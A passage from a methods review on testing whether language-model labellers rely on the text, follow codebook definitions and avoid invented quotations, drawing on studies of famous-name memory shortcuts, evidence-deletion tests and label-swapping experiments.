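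Yang and colleagues propose comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. The shares should match because a paraphrase that alters more of the text can change more answers. On one question about whether a patient could manage at home, a small model changed 6% of its answers when the paraphrase altered 5% of the text and 14% when it altered 60%. They then repeated a published study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical advice. With the paraphrase control, only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant.

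*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) instead compares an edit's effect with the model's variation between runs. This comparison is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't rule out that the model is reacting to wording. In the repeated medical study, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the variation between runs, but 12 of those 14 disappeared when Yang and colleagues used the paraphrase control.

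A strict control could also hide real effects. To check for this, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked the small model whether the patient was male. Its answer changed 87% of the time, and the method easily detected this effect. Smaller effects are harder to detect because the repeated study had only 100 patient descriptions and paraphrases sometimes alter the meaning. The study's null results are therefore weak evidence that gender and style have no effect.

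Random changes affect the famous-name test less because it measures change in a predicted direction. They should produce about equal numbers of each kind of pair, so they cancel out when the researcher subtracts 2 from 58, whereas a rate that counts every changed answer adds them together. But a famous name could still differ from a control name in ways other than fame, such as the gender or region it suggests. Wang and Song therefore gave each public figure up to four controls: a name with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed by a single edit, and an unrelated name matched on gender and region. If names with the same surname had received the same labels, the surname would have been a better explanation than memory of the person.

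An edit can also change what the model infers about things the text leaves out. In an experiment with simulated shoppers described in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a model told that a product cost $8 instead of $5 inferred that competitors' prices and past prices had changed too. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) makes the same point about simulated people in general. Stating the competitors' prices would fix them, but would also make them more prominent. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) proposes telling the model which factor the experiment varies, and over what range. This could be reasonable for a simulated shopper, but would spoil many tests of a labeller by changing the behaviour being tested. In Wang and Song's study, a one-sentence warning that the person might share a name with a public figure eliminated the shortcut. A better approach for labelling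 is to make the same change in several ways. If the label changes whether the researcher deletes the sentence about a strike, replaces it or rewrites the article without it, an accident of wording is a less likely explanation.

### Leftover evidence and faulty edits

If the researcher deletes only the first sentence of the Port Ellery story, the second still contains "the strike would last until Friday". OTHER therefore remains correct, but a test whose expected answer is "cannot determine" would count it as a failure. Deng and colleagues point out that fact-checking datasets are especially prone to this problem, because annotators usually mark enough evidence to settle a claim without marking all of it.

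Their test removes whatever evidence the model cites, asks again, and repeats this for four rounds. A model that keeps its verdict after the first round may have found another sentence that supports it, but one that keeps it after the fourth is more likely to be using memory. For their training data, they also had three models search for further evidence and added the sentences that a majority found. This probably catches most of the remaining evidence, though all three models could miss the same sentence. Someone who has not seen the original could also apply the codebook to the edited text. Another option is to write texts without evidence from scratch, as Wang and Song did.

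The edits can be wrong, especially when a model writes them. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to test items, usually changing the correct answer. They advised against automating these edits, because a program that can reliably change the correct answer usually has to be able to do the task already. For many of their datasets, one person could produce roughly 1,000 items in about a week.

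Current models can write such edits much faster, but people still need to check them. When three annotators reviewed 100 pieces of model-written evidence for *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), they judged that 91% made the intended change and 88% supported the intended label. If the rest had stayed in the test, a perfect labeller could have appeared to fail about 12% of the items. Ravuru and Srivastava used GPT-4o to write each edit, a program to confirm that the surface pattern was gone, and a different model to check whether the meaning had survived.

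Gardner and colleagues also warn against looking at a model's answers while writing the edits. The writer tends to drift towards edits that fool that model, so the failure rate partly reflects the search for failures.

### Artificial texts

Test texts are often short and tidy. One of Wang and Song's silent texts reads "[NAME] recently joined a community choir and has been practising every evening", and they acknowledge that real corpora are longer and noisier. A labeller might behave differently on a full news article, which contains more irrelevant material but also more to base a label on. Researchers can reduce this problem by editing texts from their own corpus, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with real tweets about airlines.

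Even a realistic test doesn't measure how common an error is in the corpus. The 14-point effect applies only to silent texts that name a famous person. In a corpus of 100,000 texts, it amounts to about 280 unsupported labels if such texts make up 2% of the corpus, and 5,600 if they make up 40%. The researcher therefore needs to count these texts or estimate their number from an ordinary random sample.

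### What a pass rules out

Even if the labeller had returned "cannot determine" for all 400 famous names, the true failure rate on similar texts could be as high as about 0.75%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval. The labeller could also still count strikes as protests, which the test did not check. Gardner and colleagues describe such tests as having only negative predictive power, meaning they can show that a model is wrong but cannot confirm that it is right. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of commercial sentiment models that correctly treated "I am a black woman" as neutral. This result ruled out one crude form of bias but left subtler forms untested.

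Ordinary accuracy tests have the same limitation, so it is hardly a reason to prefer them. But because of it, researchers should choose tests for the errors that would damage their study. If a study compares newspapers that cover strikes to different degrees, a test involving strikes matters more than one involving typos.

A model can also pass because its developers trained it on similar items. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like their test items to the training data, most of the models did very well on the test. Some of what BERT learned carried over to new kinds of sentence. But when the training examples left out passive sentences that implied the sentence paired with them, BERT got none of those right on the test, apparently because it had learned that a passive never implies its paired sentence. Published test items may end up in later models' training data, so new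 items based on the researcher's own codebook are safer.

### Chance findings

Edits are cheap, which makes it tempting to try many of them. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests on a labeller that has none of the faults in question, the chance that at least one gives *p* < 0.05 is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

Wang and Song guarded against this by dividing their 995 public figures into two groups before collecting any data. They used 300 to look for patterns and wrote down ten predictions for each model. Then they locked the analysis plan and tested the predictions once on the other 695, correcting for the number of tests.

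One effect did not replicate in the second group. In the first group, GPT-5.6 Luna rated job applicants with sparse profiles 0.36 points higher for leadership, on a ten-point scale, if they had a famous name. In the second group, the difference was 0.15 points (corrected *p* = 0.14). The effect may still be real, since the uncorrected interval excluded zero, but the first estimate was probably too high.

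Wang and Song count 29 of their 30 predictions as confirmed, which is generous. Ten of the predictions were that Claude Sonnet 5.5 would show no effect, and a non-significant result doesn't establish that. Confirming a prediction of no effect requires a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any effect that would matter to the study.

A researcher who rewrites the prompt after a failed test needs to test the new prompt on fresh items, just as a researcher who revises a codebook needs to test it on fresh texts.

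## Do labels depend on the text being labelled?

A model that already knows the answer can label an article correctly without using the article. To detect this, researchers can write texts that contradict what the model remembers or omit the relevant fact, as Wang and Song did with the names of famous people. They can also take a complete text and delete the sentences the model cites as evidence, as Deng and colleagues did in fact-checking. In both experiments, some models kept answering when the evidence was missing, but at very different rates.

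### Famous names in ordinary lives

Wang and Song started with the 1,000 people whose English Wikipedia pages had the most views in the year to October 2026, and dropped five entries that were not individuals, such as a duo and a dynasty. They looked up each person's occupation, age, country and gender in Wikidata, a public database, to establish what a model might remember. With the control names, they had 4,901 names, and they put each one into four short texts about an ordinary life:

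- One text contradicts the famous person's details outright, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg.
- One contradicts them indirectly, with a birth year of 1968 and a job fixing leaking pipes.
- One leaves the details out and mentions only something like joining a community choir.
- One gives details that match the famous person's.

The models chose an occupation from 16 categories, a country from six and an age bracket from five, or answered "cannot determine". Wang and Song instructed them to use only what the text stated or clearly implied. Across all stages, the experiment used 121,594 different prompts, and GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each answered every prompt once.

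In a separate test, the models recognised 93% to 99% of the famous people and gave the right occupation for more than 90% of those, so they could have answered from memory in almost every case. But when the text contradicted the remembered facts, no model chose a remembered label. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got about 6% of occupations wrong when the text only implied them, but its mistakes were not biased towards the famous person's occupation.

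When the text did not contain the answer, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the remembered occupation 17.0 percentage points more often for famous names than for synthetic ones (95% interval 14.5 to 19.3). The difference was 14.9 points for age and 6.8 for country. It never supplied a remembered label for a synthetic name, or for a name that shared only the famous person's first name or surname. It did so about 1% of the time for names one edit away from a famous name. The other two models answered "cannot determine" on all three fields for every name. With no failures in 995 texts, their true failure rate on similar texts could still be as high as about 0.3%.

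GPT-5.6 Luna gave 359 unsupported labels to famous names, and 354 of them (98.6%) were true of the famous person. Checking these labels against an encyclopedia would therefore have marked nearly all of them correct. The model supplied no remembered occupations for the 14 people it had not recognised. That fits the explanation, but the group is small. Even if the model supplied remembered occupations 17% of the time, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing none among 14 people.

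The shortcut was also much more common for some people than for others. The effect on occupation was 30.7 points for people whose Wikipedia pages attracted steady attention and 7.3 points for those with a single month of it. It was 23.6 points for politicians and 13.9 for film and television personalities. Suppose a researcher codes whether each newspaper article states the person's occupation, to test whether newspapers explain who newcomers are more often than who household names are. Even if no article stated an occupation, labels with these error rates would show a 23-point gap between the two groups.

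A text about Sheryl Crow arguably implies an occupation even if it doesn't state one, because most readers would assume that it means the singer. Nothing in the texts that don't state an occupation rules this out, and a researcher who wants names to count as evidence can say so in the codebook. GPT-5.6 Luna used the name in about one case in six, so it didn't consistently follow either rule, whether names count as evidence or not.

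### Threats and rewards in the prompt

Wang and Song then added one sentence to the prompt. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often GPT-5.6 Luna gave the remembered label for famous names than for synthetic ones when the text gave no information about the label.

| Added sentence | Occupation | Age | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 14.9 | 6.8 |
| Work as fast as possible, without deliberating | 20.0 | 16.8 | 11.0 |
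| Experts will check the labels, and inaccurate annotators will lose the job | 25.7 | 23.1 | 16.6 |
| A bonus for every label other than "cannot determine" | 29.3 | 27.4 | 14.6 |

The threat raised the occupation effect by 8.7 points and the bonus raised it by 12.4. The bonus is close to an instruction not to abstain, so its effect is unsurprising. The threat is more worrying, because a researcher might add such a sentence hoping for more careful work. It contains nothing to indicate that an expert would also leave the field blank when the text doesn't give the answer. If the model treats accuracy as being right about the world, a remembered label is likely to qualify, and 603 of its 617 unsupported labels under the threat were true. Kalai and colleagues describe the same incentive to guess, but in training instead of in the prompt. Wang and Song recommend defining accuracy in the prompt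 as faithfulness to the text, but they did not test a prompt that does so.

The effect for the other two models never exceeded 0.1 points with the same added sentences. The results for GPT-5.6 Luna held up in the 695 people whom Wang and Song had set aside for confirmation, where the occupation effect was 16.3 points, the threat added 8.7 and the bonus added 14.2.

### Two safeguards and what they cost

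Wang and Song tested two ways to stop the shortcut. One reminded the model that the person might share a name with a public figure but was not that figure. The other was name masking, which replaces each name with a placeholder such as "[PERSON]". Both reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's remembered labels for occupation, age and country to zero. When the text did state those facts, accuracy stayed at 99% or higher.

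The reminder lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's gender-labelling accuracy from 85.9% to 77.7% on texts whose pronouns showed the person's gender. Wang and Song attribute this to excessive caution, but abstentions rose only from 8.0% to 11.2%, so more than half of the drop came from wrong labels. Masking the name raised accuracy to 100% for all three models, apparently because the name no longer distracted them from the pronouns. Masking would be a poor choice for a study that treats names as evidence of gender.

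Both safeguards are also harder to use on real news. The reminder would be false in an article that really is about the politician it names. Masking needs software that finds every name, and a model might still recognise a president from the dates and events. The comparison that Wang and Song suggest as a diagnostic may therefore be more widely useful. The researcher labels each text with and without the names and notes where the labels differ. The comparison flagged 12.5% of GPT-5.6 Luna's answers and 1.6% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's, and at most 1% of answers on texts that did contain the evidence. It doubles the number of model calls but needs no hand labels.

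### Ratings without an option to abstain

Gemini 3.8 Flash never filled in a missing occupation, age or country, but famous names affected its ratings. Wang and Song had the models rate job applicants for leadership from 1 to 10, based only on a short note. When the note mentioned only hobbies, Gemini 3.8 Flash rated applicants with famous names 0.28 points higher than applicants with ordinary names, who averaged 1.08. The scale had no "cannot determine" option, so the model had to give a number. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave almost every applicant a 5, which avoids the bias but makes the ratings useless for these notes.

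Other studies have found that irrelevant names shift judgements. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), ratings of a business model were 12 to 13 points higher with an endorsement from Peter Thiel or Elon Musk than with one from an unknown person. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) added Austrian party names to otherwise identical political statements. Models judged the statements more positively with a left-wing party's name and more negatively with a right-wing party's. In an earlier experiment, human coders reacted only to the Greens and the far-right FPÖ, whereas the models also reacted to the two centrist parties.

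The size of the shortcut also depends on the task. On the hobby-only applicant notes, GPT-5.6 Luna's occupation labels moved 4.4 points towards the famous person's occupation, about a quarter of the 17-point effect on the other silent texts, so the 17-point figure is not a general property of the model. Wang and Song also acknowledge that they collected one answer per prompt, used short template texts, and covered mostly athletes, performers and politicians who are prominent on English Wikipedia. They counted only exact matches with the remembered label, so their rates could understate how often the model used outside knowledge.

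### Deleting the evidence a model cites

Deng and colleagues studied models that decide whether a document supports a claim, refutes it or gives too little information. The model also lists the sentences it relied on. Their test, Fact-Ablated Evaluation, deletes those sentences and asks again. One of their examples is the claim "Queen is a British rock band formed in London", from FEVER, a large dataset of claims that people checked against Wikipedia. A model that does not depend on the evidence might go through the rounds like this:

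1. With the full document, the model answers SUPPORT and cites sentence 1, which does support the claim.
2. The researchers delete sentence 1. If nothing else in the document settles the claim, the right answer is now NOT ENOUGH INFO. The model answers SUPPORT again and cites sentence 7, which is irrelevant.
3. They delete sentence 7. The model still answers SUPPORT, but now cites nothing, or cites a sentence number that doesn't exist.
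4. They ask twice more, deleting any further sentences that the model cites.

Let *a*₀ be the share of claims the model gets right with the full document, and *aᵣ* the share for which it still gives that original verdict after *r* deletions. The three measures are

$$\text{Immediate Sensitivity} = 1 - \frac{a_1}{a_0}, \qquad \text{End-State Retention} = 1 - \frac{a_4}{a_0},$$

$$\text{Ideal Offset} = 1 - \frac{a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4}{4}.$$

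Immediate sensitivity is the share of its accuracy that the model loses after the first deletion. End-state retention is the share it has lost by the fourth, so despite its name, a high score means the model retained little. Ideal offset averages over all four rounds and does not divide by the starting accuracy. Deng and colleagues multiply all three by 100 and treat 100 as ideal because a model without evidence should stop giving a verdict. For example, Llama 3.1 8B was right on 83.08% of FEVER claims and still gave the original verdict on about 46.7% after the first deletion, so its immediate sensitivity was 100 × (1 − 46.7/83.08), or about 44.

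These scores would also rise if a model guessed and its verdict flipped from SUPPORT to REFUTE. Deng and colleagues checked for such flips and found them in fewer than 3% of cases for every model and dataset.

They also trained Llama 3.1 8B in two ways. Standard fine-tuning used complete documents with the correct verdicts and evidence. Their method, REAL, added a second version of each document with the evidence removed and NOT ENOUGH INFO as the correct answer. The results on FEVER were as follows.

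| Training | Accuracy with full document | Immediate sensitivity | End-state retention | Ideal offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 83.08% | 43.79 | 67.85 | 62.83 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 96.18% | 10.75 | 11.02 | 14.36 |
| REAL | 95.66% | 99.06 | 99.99 | 99.69 |

The two trained models differ by half a percentage point in accuracy, so an ordinary test would hardly distinguish them. But after the first deletion, the model with standard fine-tuning still gave the original verdict on about 86% of claims, while the REAL model did so on about 1%. When Deng and colleagues removed only the examples with deleted evidence from REAL, sensitivity fell back to 10.80, so those examples caused the change.

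Standard fine-tuning also made the original model much less sensitive, probably because of the training data. Deng and colleagues excluded claims whose correct verdict was NOT ENOUGH INFO, so the training data contained no examples in which abstaining was right. A researcher who fine-tunes a labeller only on texts with clear answers could cause the same problem.

REAL was less accurate than standard fine-tuning on one of the three other datasets, Climate-FEVER, which covers claims about the climate (74.86% compared with 84.45%). On the other two, which cover scientific and Covid-19 claims, the methods were within one percentage point of each other.

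### Evidence that remains in the document

If another sentence in the Queen document says that a British rock group formed in London under that name, SUPPORT is still correct after the first deletion. Such leftover evidence could explain some of the results for models without extra training. On FEVER, GPT-4o-mini lost 55% of its accuracy after one deletion and 78% after four, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost 75% after one and 98% after four. Some of the accuracy that remained after the first deletion may have come from sentences that the later rounds removed.

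The evidence clearly affected the verdicts of models without special training, even if some of them also used memory. In Deng and colleagues' results, all five such models lost at least two-thirds of their accuracy on FEVER by the last round, and at least 93% of it on the scientific claims. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that such models rely more on memory than on the evidence.

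However, leftover evidence is a poor explanation for the gap between the two trained models. The model with standard fine-tuning cited 85.10% of the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence, and the REAL model cited 85.89%. The first deletion therefore removed about the same share of known evidence for each, so the difference between keeping 86% and keeping 1% of verdicts must come mostly from the models.

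If about 14% of the marked evidence remained after the first deletion, some documents probably still supported their claims, and a perfect fact-checker would have kept those verdicts. The REAL model kept almost none, so it may have learned to abstain whenever the most obvious evidence is missing, even if enough remains. A researcher could test this by taking documents with two sentences that are each sufficient for the verdict, deleting one, and checking whether the verdict stays the same.

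Deng and colleagues also offer evidence of memory use from the original model's internal activity. As they deleted sentences, this activity moved closer to the pattern the model showed when it had the claim without a document. This is consistent with a return to memory, but some movement would be expected anyway, because a document with fewer relevant sentences is more like no document.

### Memory, guessing and instructions

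Two of Wang and Song's three models never filled a gap from memory, while every model that Deng and colleagues tested without extra training kept some verdicts after the evidence was removed. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Wang and Song tested models from 2026 and told them to answer "cannot determine" when the text gave too little information. Deng and colleagues tested older and mostly smaller models. Their fact-checking prompts also contained a possible answer, so a model asked whether Queen is a British rock band only had to agree, while a model asked for a person's occupation had to supply one. Neither experiment varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. Running Fact-Ablated Evaluation on GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be a good first step towards finding out.

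Wang and Song also have better evidence that memory caused the labels, since the same texts with unknown names produced no such labels. Deng and colleagues had no comparable control. A model that never abstains has to guess, and it can guess from the wording of the claim as well as from memory.

An experiment with invented patients shows that models can answer without evidence even about cases they could not have memorised. Andrew (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs*, asked models whether a diagnosis came before, after or at the same time as the start of treatment. An AI editor then removed the timing information from the notes without leaving a trace. On 238 notes where the edit seemed to remove all evidence of the order, Mistral Small 3.2 gave an answer 75.6% of the time before the edit and 27.7% after it. When the editor lightly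 reworded notes but kept the order, the rate barely changed (72.3% and 72.1%), so rewording alone does not explain the drop.

Some of the remaining answers may have been based on traces of evidence left in the notes. The remaining answers matched the original order 51.5% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have been right for about 35% of the full set of notes. The same model edited the notes, judged whether the order had been removed and was tested on the edited notes, so it may have missed clues in all three roles.

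Andrew found that a model may abstain because a note says evidence is missing, even when the evidence is still there. In 579 other notes, the only change was an added sentence stating that the timing information had been left out. Mistral had answered 58.9% of these notes and now answered none, although the information was as available as before. A test that replaces deleted evidence with a notice can therefore measure the response to the notice rather than to the deletion. BioClinicalBERT, a smaller model trained to abstain using examples with such notices, abstained on 99% of test notes that had them. When the editor removed the timing without adding a notice, it abstained on none of 81 notes, and its accuracy fell from 93.8% to 59.3%. REAL's deletions left no notice, but its training and its test used the same kind of deletion, so its near-perfect score may not carry over to other kinds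 of missing evidence.

Models can also mislabel texts that contradict their memory, although Wang and Song's three models made no such errors. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* tested seven mostly older models on claims with real or falsified evidence. When a model had been consistently right about a claim without any evidence, it kept its verdict against false evidence 30% to 72% of the time, depending on the model. That is the right result in fact-checking, but in labelling it means the model ignored the text. When a model had been consistently wrong and the evidence was accurate, it corrected itself only 25% to 44% of the time, which is a failure in both tasks. Wang and Song's texts stated their facts in a sentence or two, so their result may not hold for longer or less direct evidence.

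Making a model abstain more often can also make it abstain when it shouldn't. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026), which tests clinical decisions with missing information, found that models judged too early more often than they abstained needlessly, and that reducing one error increased the other. It calls this trade-off inevitable, which seems too strong, since name masking removed every remembered label for occupation, age and country without reducing accuracy on texts that stated the facts. But those texts were very easy, and the missing information could never be worked out from what remained.

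### Invented quotations

In qualitative research, a label often comes with a quotation from an interview, and an invented quotation is direct evidence that part of the output did not come from the text. Jowsey and colleagues found a high rate of fabrication, but their set-up was demanding. They uploaded each dataset whole and asked Copilot for four to eight themes, with quotations for every theme, in at most 800 words. They gave no instruction for themes without a suitable quotation. They counted a quotation as fabricated if a search for it, in full and in runs of three words, found nothing similar. Copilot gave an average of 4.4 correct quotations per dataset, 0.6 altered ones and 6.6 fabricated ones. Most of its themes and quotations came from the first two or three pages, although some datasets ran to more than 150, so even the genuine quotations were little evidence of what most of the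 text contained.

*Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* returned to one of those datasets, interviews about parenting with traits of borderline personality disorder. Copilot had earlier fabricated seven of its eight quotations from these interviews and altered the other. GPT-4o coded one interview at a time and produced 273 quotations. The study counts all 21 in its sample as verbatim, but four had words missing from the middle, and an exact text search would have rejected them. With no fabrications among 21, the true fabrication rate could be as high as about 13%. The improvement is large, but the model, the prompt, the length of the input and the order of the steps all changed. Giving the same model the interviews first together and then one by one would show how much the length matters.

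Hill and colleagues checked the quotations that newer models took from one focus-group transcript. ChatGPT-5 had no unsupported quotations among 34, Claude 4 Sonnet had none among 79, and QualiGPT, a coding tool built on ChatGPT, had two among 55. But the models also quoted the researchers leading the discussion as if they were participants. ChatGPT-5 did this once, Claude 4 Sonnet eight times and QualiGPT five times. A text search would have missed these errors because the words were in the transcript. With partial matches also counted as errors, the error rates were 8.8%, 10.1% and 18.2% respectively. Removing the researchers' speech before giving the models the transcript would prevent the most common error, but it would also remove context that the models might need.

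The wording of the prompt affects how easy the quotations are to check. The first prompt in *Attitudes and Willingness to Participate in Drug Clinical Trials* allowed paraphrases, and the researchers had to require exact quotations before they could verify them. Even then, such a check covers only what the model quoted. *Examining Increased Ritalin and Adderall Use Among Low-Income People Who Use Drugs* found no invented material in Claude's coding of the interviews, but a comparison with the full transcripts showed that Claude had left out relevant passages.

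Examples in the prompt are another possible source of invented content. In *Deductively coding psychosocial autopsy interview data*, a study of interviews about people who died by suicide, fabrication was rare, but the invented passages often had the same sentence structure as the prompt's examples. The researchers suggested that the examples might have caused the fabrications but did not test this. A controlled ablation could test it by replacing the examples while keeping the interviews the same. If the invented passages changed to match the new examples, the examples would be their likely source.

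## Do models apply the researcher's definitions?

A labeller can rely entirely on the text and still apply the wrong definition to it. Halterman and Keith compare four protest codebooks and give the example "a group of angry youth smashed the windows of businesses". ACE includes riots in its definition of protest, CAMEO makes them a subclass, and ACLED excludes them. The Crowd Counting Consortium has a category for peaceful rallies in favour of a policy, while CAMEO codes them as diplomatic cooperation.

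Suppose one team studies whether peaceful demonstrations cost a government votes, and another studies street unrest of every kind. They need different counts from the same newspapers. If both use a model that applies the everyday sense of "protest" regardless of their codebooks, they will get the same count, and it will measure neither concept. An agreement score may not reveal this because, as Pita explains, the everyday sense and the researcher's definition lead to the same label on most texts.

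### Seven tests

In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith propose seven tests of whether a model follows a codebook. The table applies them to the Port Ellery codebook and a new report, in which 200 dockworkers march peacefully through the town. The correct label is PROTEST.

| Test | What the researcher does | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Valid labels | Runs the labeller as usual | Any label in the codebook |
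| Definition recovery | Replaces the report with the codebook's own definition of RIOT | RIOT |
| Example recovery | Replaces the report with an example the codebook gives for PROTEST | PROTEST |
| Order of categories | Reverses or shuffles the definitions | The same label as before |
| Exclusion rule | Adds a rule that PROTEST does not apply to texts about elephants, and mentions elephants in the report | Anything but PROTEST |
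| Uninformative names | Renames the labels LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and LABEL_3 | LABEL_1 |
| Swapped names | Gives the definition of PROTEST the name RIOT, and moves the other names too | RIOT |

The two recovery tests only check whether the model can find a passage already in the prompt, so passing them is weak evidence that it can apply a definition to a new text. Failing them is a clear warning that it may not be able to.

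To test whether a model follows an exclusion rule, the researcher has it label each text four times, with and without the rule "This category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant" in the codebook, and with and without "And we also support elephants" at the end of the text. The label should change only when both are present. A model that ignores the rule still gets three of the four versions right, so Halterman and Keith require a correct answer on all four.

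### Results for small models of 2024

Halterman and Keith ran the tests on short reports of political violence in Pakistan from the BFRS dataset, which has 12 categories. The models were Mistral-7B, Llama-8B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-NeMo-12B, all small open models in use in 2024. They have 7 to 12 billion parameters and are far weaker than today's leading models.

All four models except OLMo-7B did well on valid labels and the two recovery tests. Category order affected the labels of all four. Halterman and Keith ran the remaining tests on Mistral-7B and Llama-8B only. Both did poorly on the exclusion rule, and both did worse when the label names were uninformative or swapped.

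Ordinary errors probably explain part of the poor result on the exclusion rule. Mistral-7B labelled only 49% of the reports correctly with the normal codebook, so it was unlikely to get all four versions right for more than about half of them.

The models also labelled text poorly in general. Their weighted F1 was 0.53 to 0.57 on the Pakistani reports and 0.61 to 0.65 on US protest news from the Crowd Counting Consortium, where always giving the most common label would have scored 0.51. On sentences from party manifestos, with 142 possible categories, it was only 0.15 to 0.19.

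Halterman and Keith removed parts of the codebook from the prompt and reran Mistral-7B on the Pakistani reports to see which parts mattered. Removing clarifications and examples generally lowered F1, as expected. But when they also removed the definitions, leaving only the label names, F1 rose. They suggest that the model was not fully following the definitions. The short definitions may instead have misled the model without their clarifications. For example, BFRS defines terrorism as premeditated, politically motivated violence against noncombatants, which also fits many assassinations. A separate clarification assigns attacks on a specific person to ASSASSINATION, the largest category.

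Definitions usually help more than this. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on a scheme that depends on fine distinctions. The label is THREATEN when an activist announces a hunger strike, PROTEST when the activist carries it out, and YIELD when the activist ends it after negotiations. Average macro F1 was 0.457 with label names alone, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 with added examples and rules for difficult cases. All four models improved at each step.

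Halterman and Keith also read 136 of Mistral-7B's outputs. Of the 62 from the manifestos, 45% broke the label rules, for example by giving two labels or inventing one. The rate was 0% for the Pakistani reports and 2% for the US protest news, so the very long list of manifesto categories may have caused the errors. The manifesto sample covered 50 different categories and probably overrepresents rare ones, so 45% is not an estimate for the whole corpus.

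A format check would catch those errors, but it would miss the further 29% of manifesto outputs that had a permitted label and a mistake in meaning or reasoning. In the US data, the model labelled one event RALLY, apparently because the article used the word "rally", although the event fitted the definition of DEMONSTRATION. The same word matching sometimes gave the right answer, as when a sentence about "peaceful negotiations" got the label PEACE. Halterman and Keith disagreed with the reference label in 4% to 10% of the outputs they read, depending on the dataset, so not every mismatch was a model error.

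### Swapped names in later studies

Mishra and colleagues repeated the swapped-name test in November 2026 on the same three datasets, with ten rearrangements and 1,000 texts from each dataset. The table gives their results for Mistral-7B. The last column is the share of texts on which a random label would match the swapped definition.

| Dataset | Followed the swapped definition | Kept the original label | Neither | Random choice |
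|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests (8 labels) | 10.8% | 55.8% | 33.5% | 12.5% |
| Violence in Pakistan (12 labels) | 12.9% | 20.9% | 66.2% | 8.3% |
| Manifestos (49 labels) | 3.2% | 30.3% | 66.5% | 2.0% |

Mistral-7B followed the swapped definitions about as often as it would have by chance, but it didn't always rely on the names either. In Halterman and Keith's tests with the normal codebook, it labelled about 63% of the US articles and 49% of the Pakistani reports correctly. So swapping the names changed little on the US articles, while on the Pakistani reports it disrupted the answers without shifting them to the new labels.

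Larger models were not clearly better. Mishra and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on 200 texts per dataset with one rearrangement. It followed the swapped definitions on 24.5% of texts in each event dataset, well above chance, but on none of the manifesto sentences. An older 8-billion-parameter Llama model followed them on 28% and 18% of texts in the two event datasets and on 7% of the manifesto sentences.

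In the tests by He and colleagues, the same models did fairly well with placeholder names but badly with swapped ones. Their average accuracy was about 0.61 with the normal codebooks. Weighted F1 was 0.52 to 0.57 with placeholder names, depending on the codebook, and 0.08 to 0.11 with swapped names. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, and some of the definitions still mentioned other labels by their original names, which may have given the models hints. But a model that used only the names could not have scored above 0.5 with placeholders. These models could use definitions, but they mostly stopped following them when a familiar name conflicted with the definition.

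### What a failed swap proves

A human coder who found the name RIOT above a definition of peaceful demonstrations might assume a misprint and keep labelling marches PROTEST. That would be a reasonable reading of a contradictory instruction, but the test would count the same answer from a model as a failure. He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give the altered codebooks to human coders, so it is unclear how people would score.

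The prompts also contained contradictory instructions. He and colleagues renamed the codebook entries but left the general instruction unchanged, so it still required the model to code "protest to request" as PROTEST, even though that name now belonged to another definition. A model that answered PROTEST was therefore following the general instruction but violating the codebook. They conclude that their swap cannot separate the effect of relying on familiar names from the effect of conflicting guidance.

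The BFRS results in Mishra and colleagues' study may have a similar problem. They moved each codebook entry without changing its text, and some BFRS entries name other categories. According to the riots entry, for example, a crowd's attack on police is a "violent political demonstration".

When a researcher's codebook contains a mistake, a model's refusal to answer may be more useful than any label it could give. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, gave four models false definitions for a task about whether one sentence follows from another. For instance, they defined "contradiction" as a case where the second sentence must be true if the first is. GPT-4 declined to answer because the definitions conflicted, while the three smaller models answered anyway.

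When Mohammadi and colleagues only swapped correct definitions between labels, GPT-4 did answer, and its correlation with the correct labels fell from 0.83 to 0.74. But they do not make clear whether the original or the swapped labels counted as correct. The small drop means that GPT-4 mostly ignored the swap if the original labels counted as correct, and mostly followed it if the swapped labels did.

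A failed swap is therefore good evidence that a researcher can't freely redefine a familiar word, but only weak evidence that the model would ignore a modest exclusion such as ACLED's rule on strikes. None of these tests included a leading model from 2025 or 2026, and newer models may well do better.

Uninformative names avoid the contradiction, so they are a better routine test. Tai and Li rerun the labeller with names such as L001 and compare each category's F1 with and without its real name. If PROTEST scores much higher with its name, the model is getting information from the name that the written definition doesn't provide. That information could be harmless, or it could be the everyday meaning that the researcher wanted to exclude. Tai and Li treat the difference as a reason to look at the category, not as proof that its name is wrong.

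### Narrower and broader definitions

Researchers often define a label more narrowly or broadly than people do in everyday usage. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested how this affects nine models, from Mistral-7B to the much larger DeepSeek-V3, on five datasets of toxic or hateful language. They replaced each dataset's definition with one from a related project. Narrow definitions, which required an attack on someone's race, religion or similar identity, led the models to apply the label 7 to 12 percentage points too rarely. The two broadest definitions led them to apply it 9 to 13 points too often.

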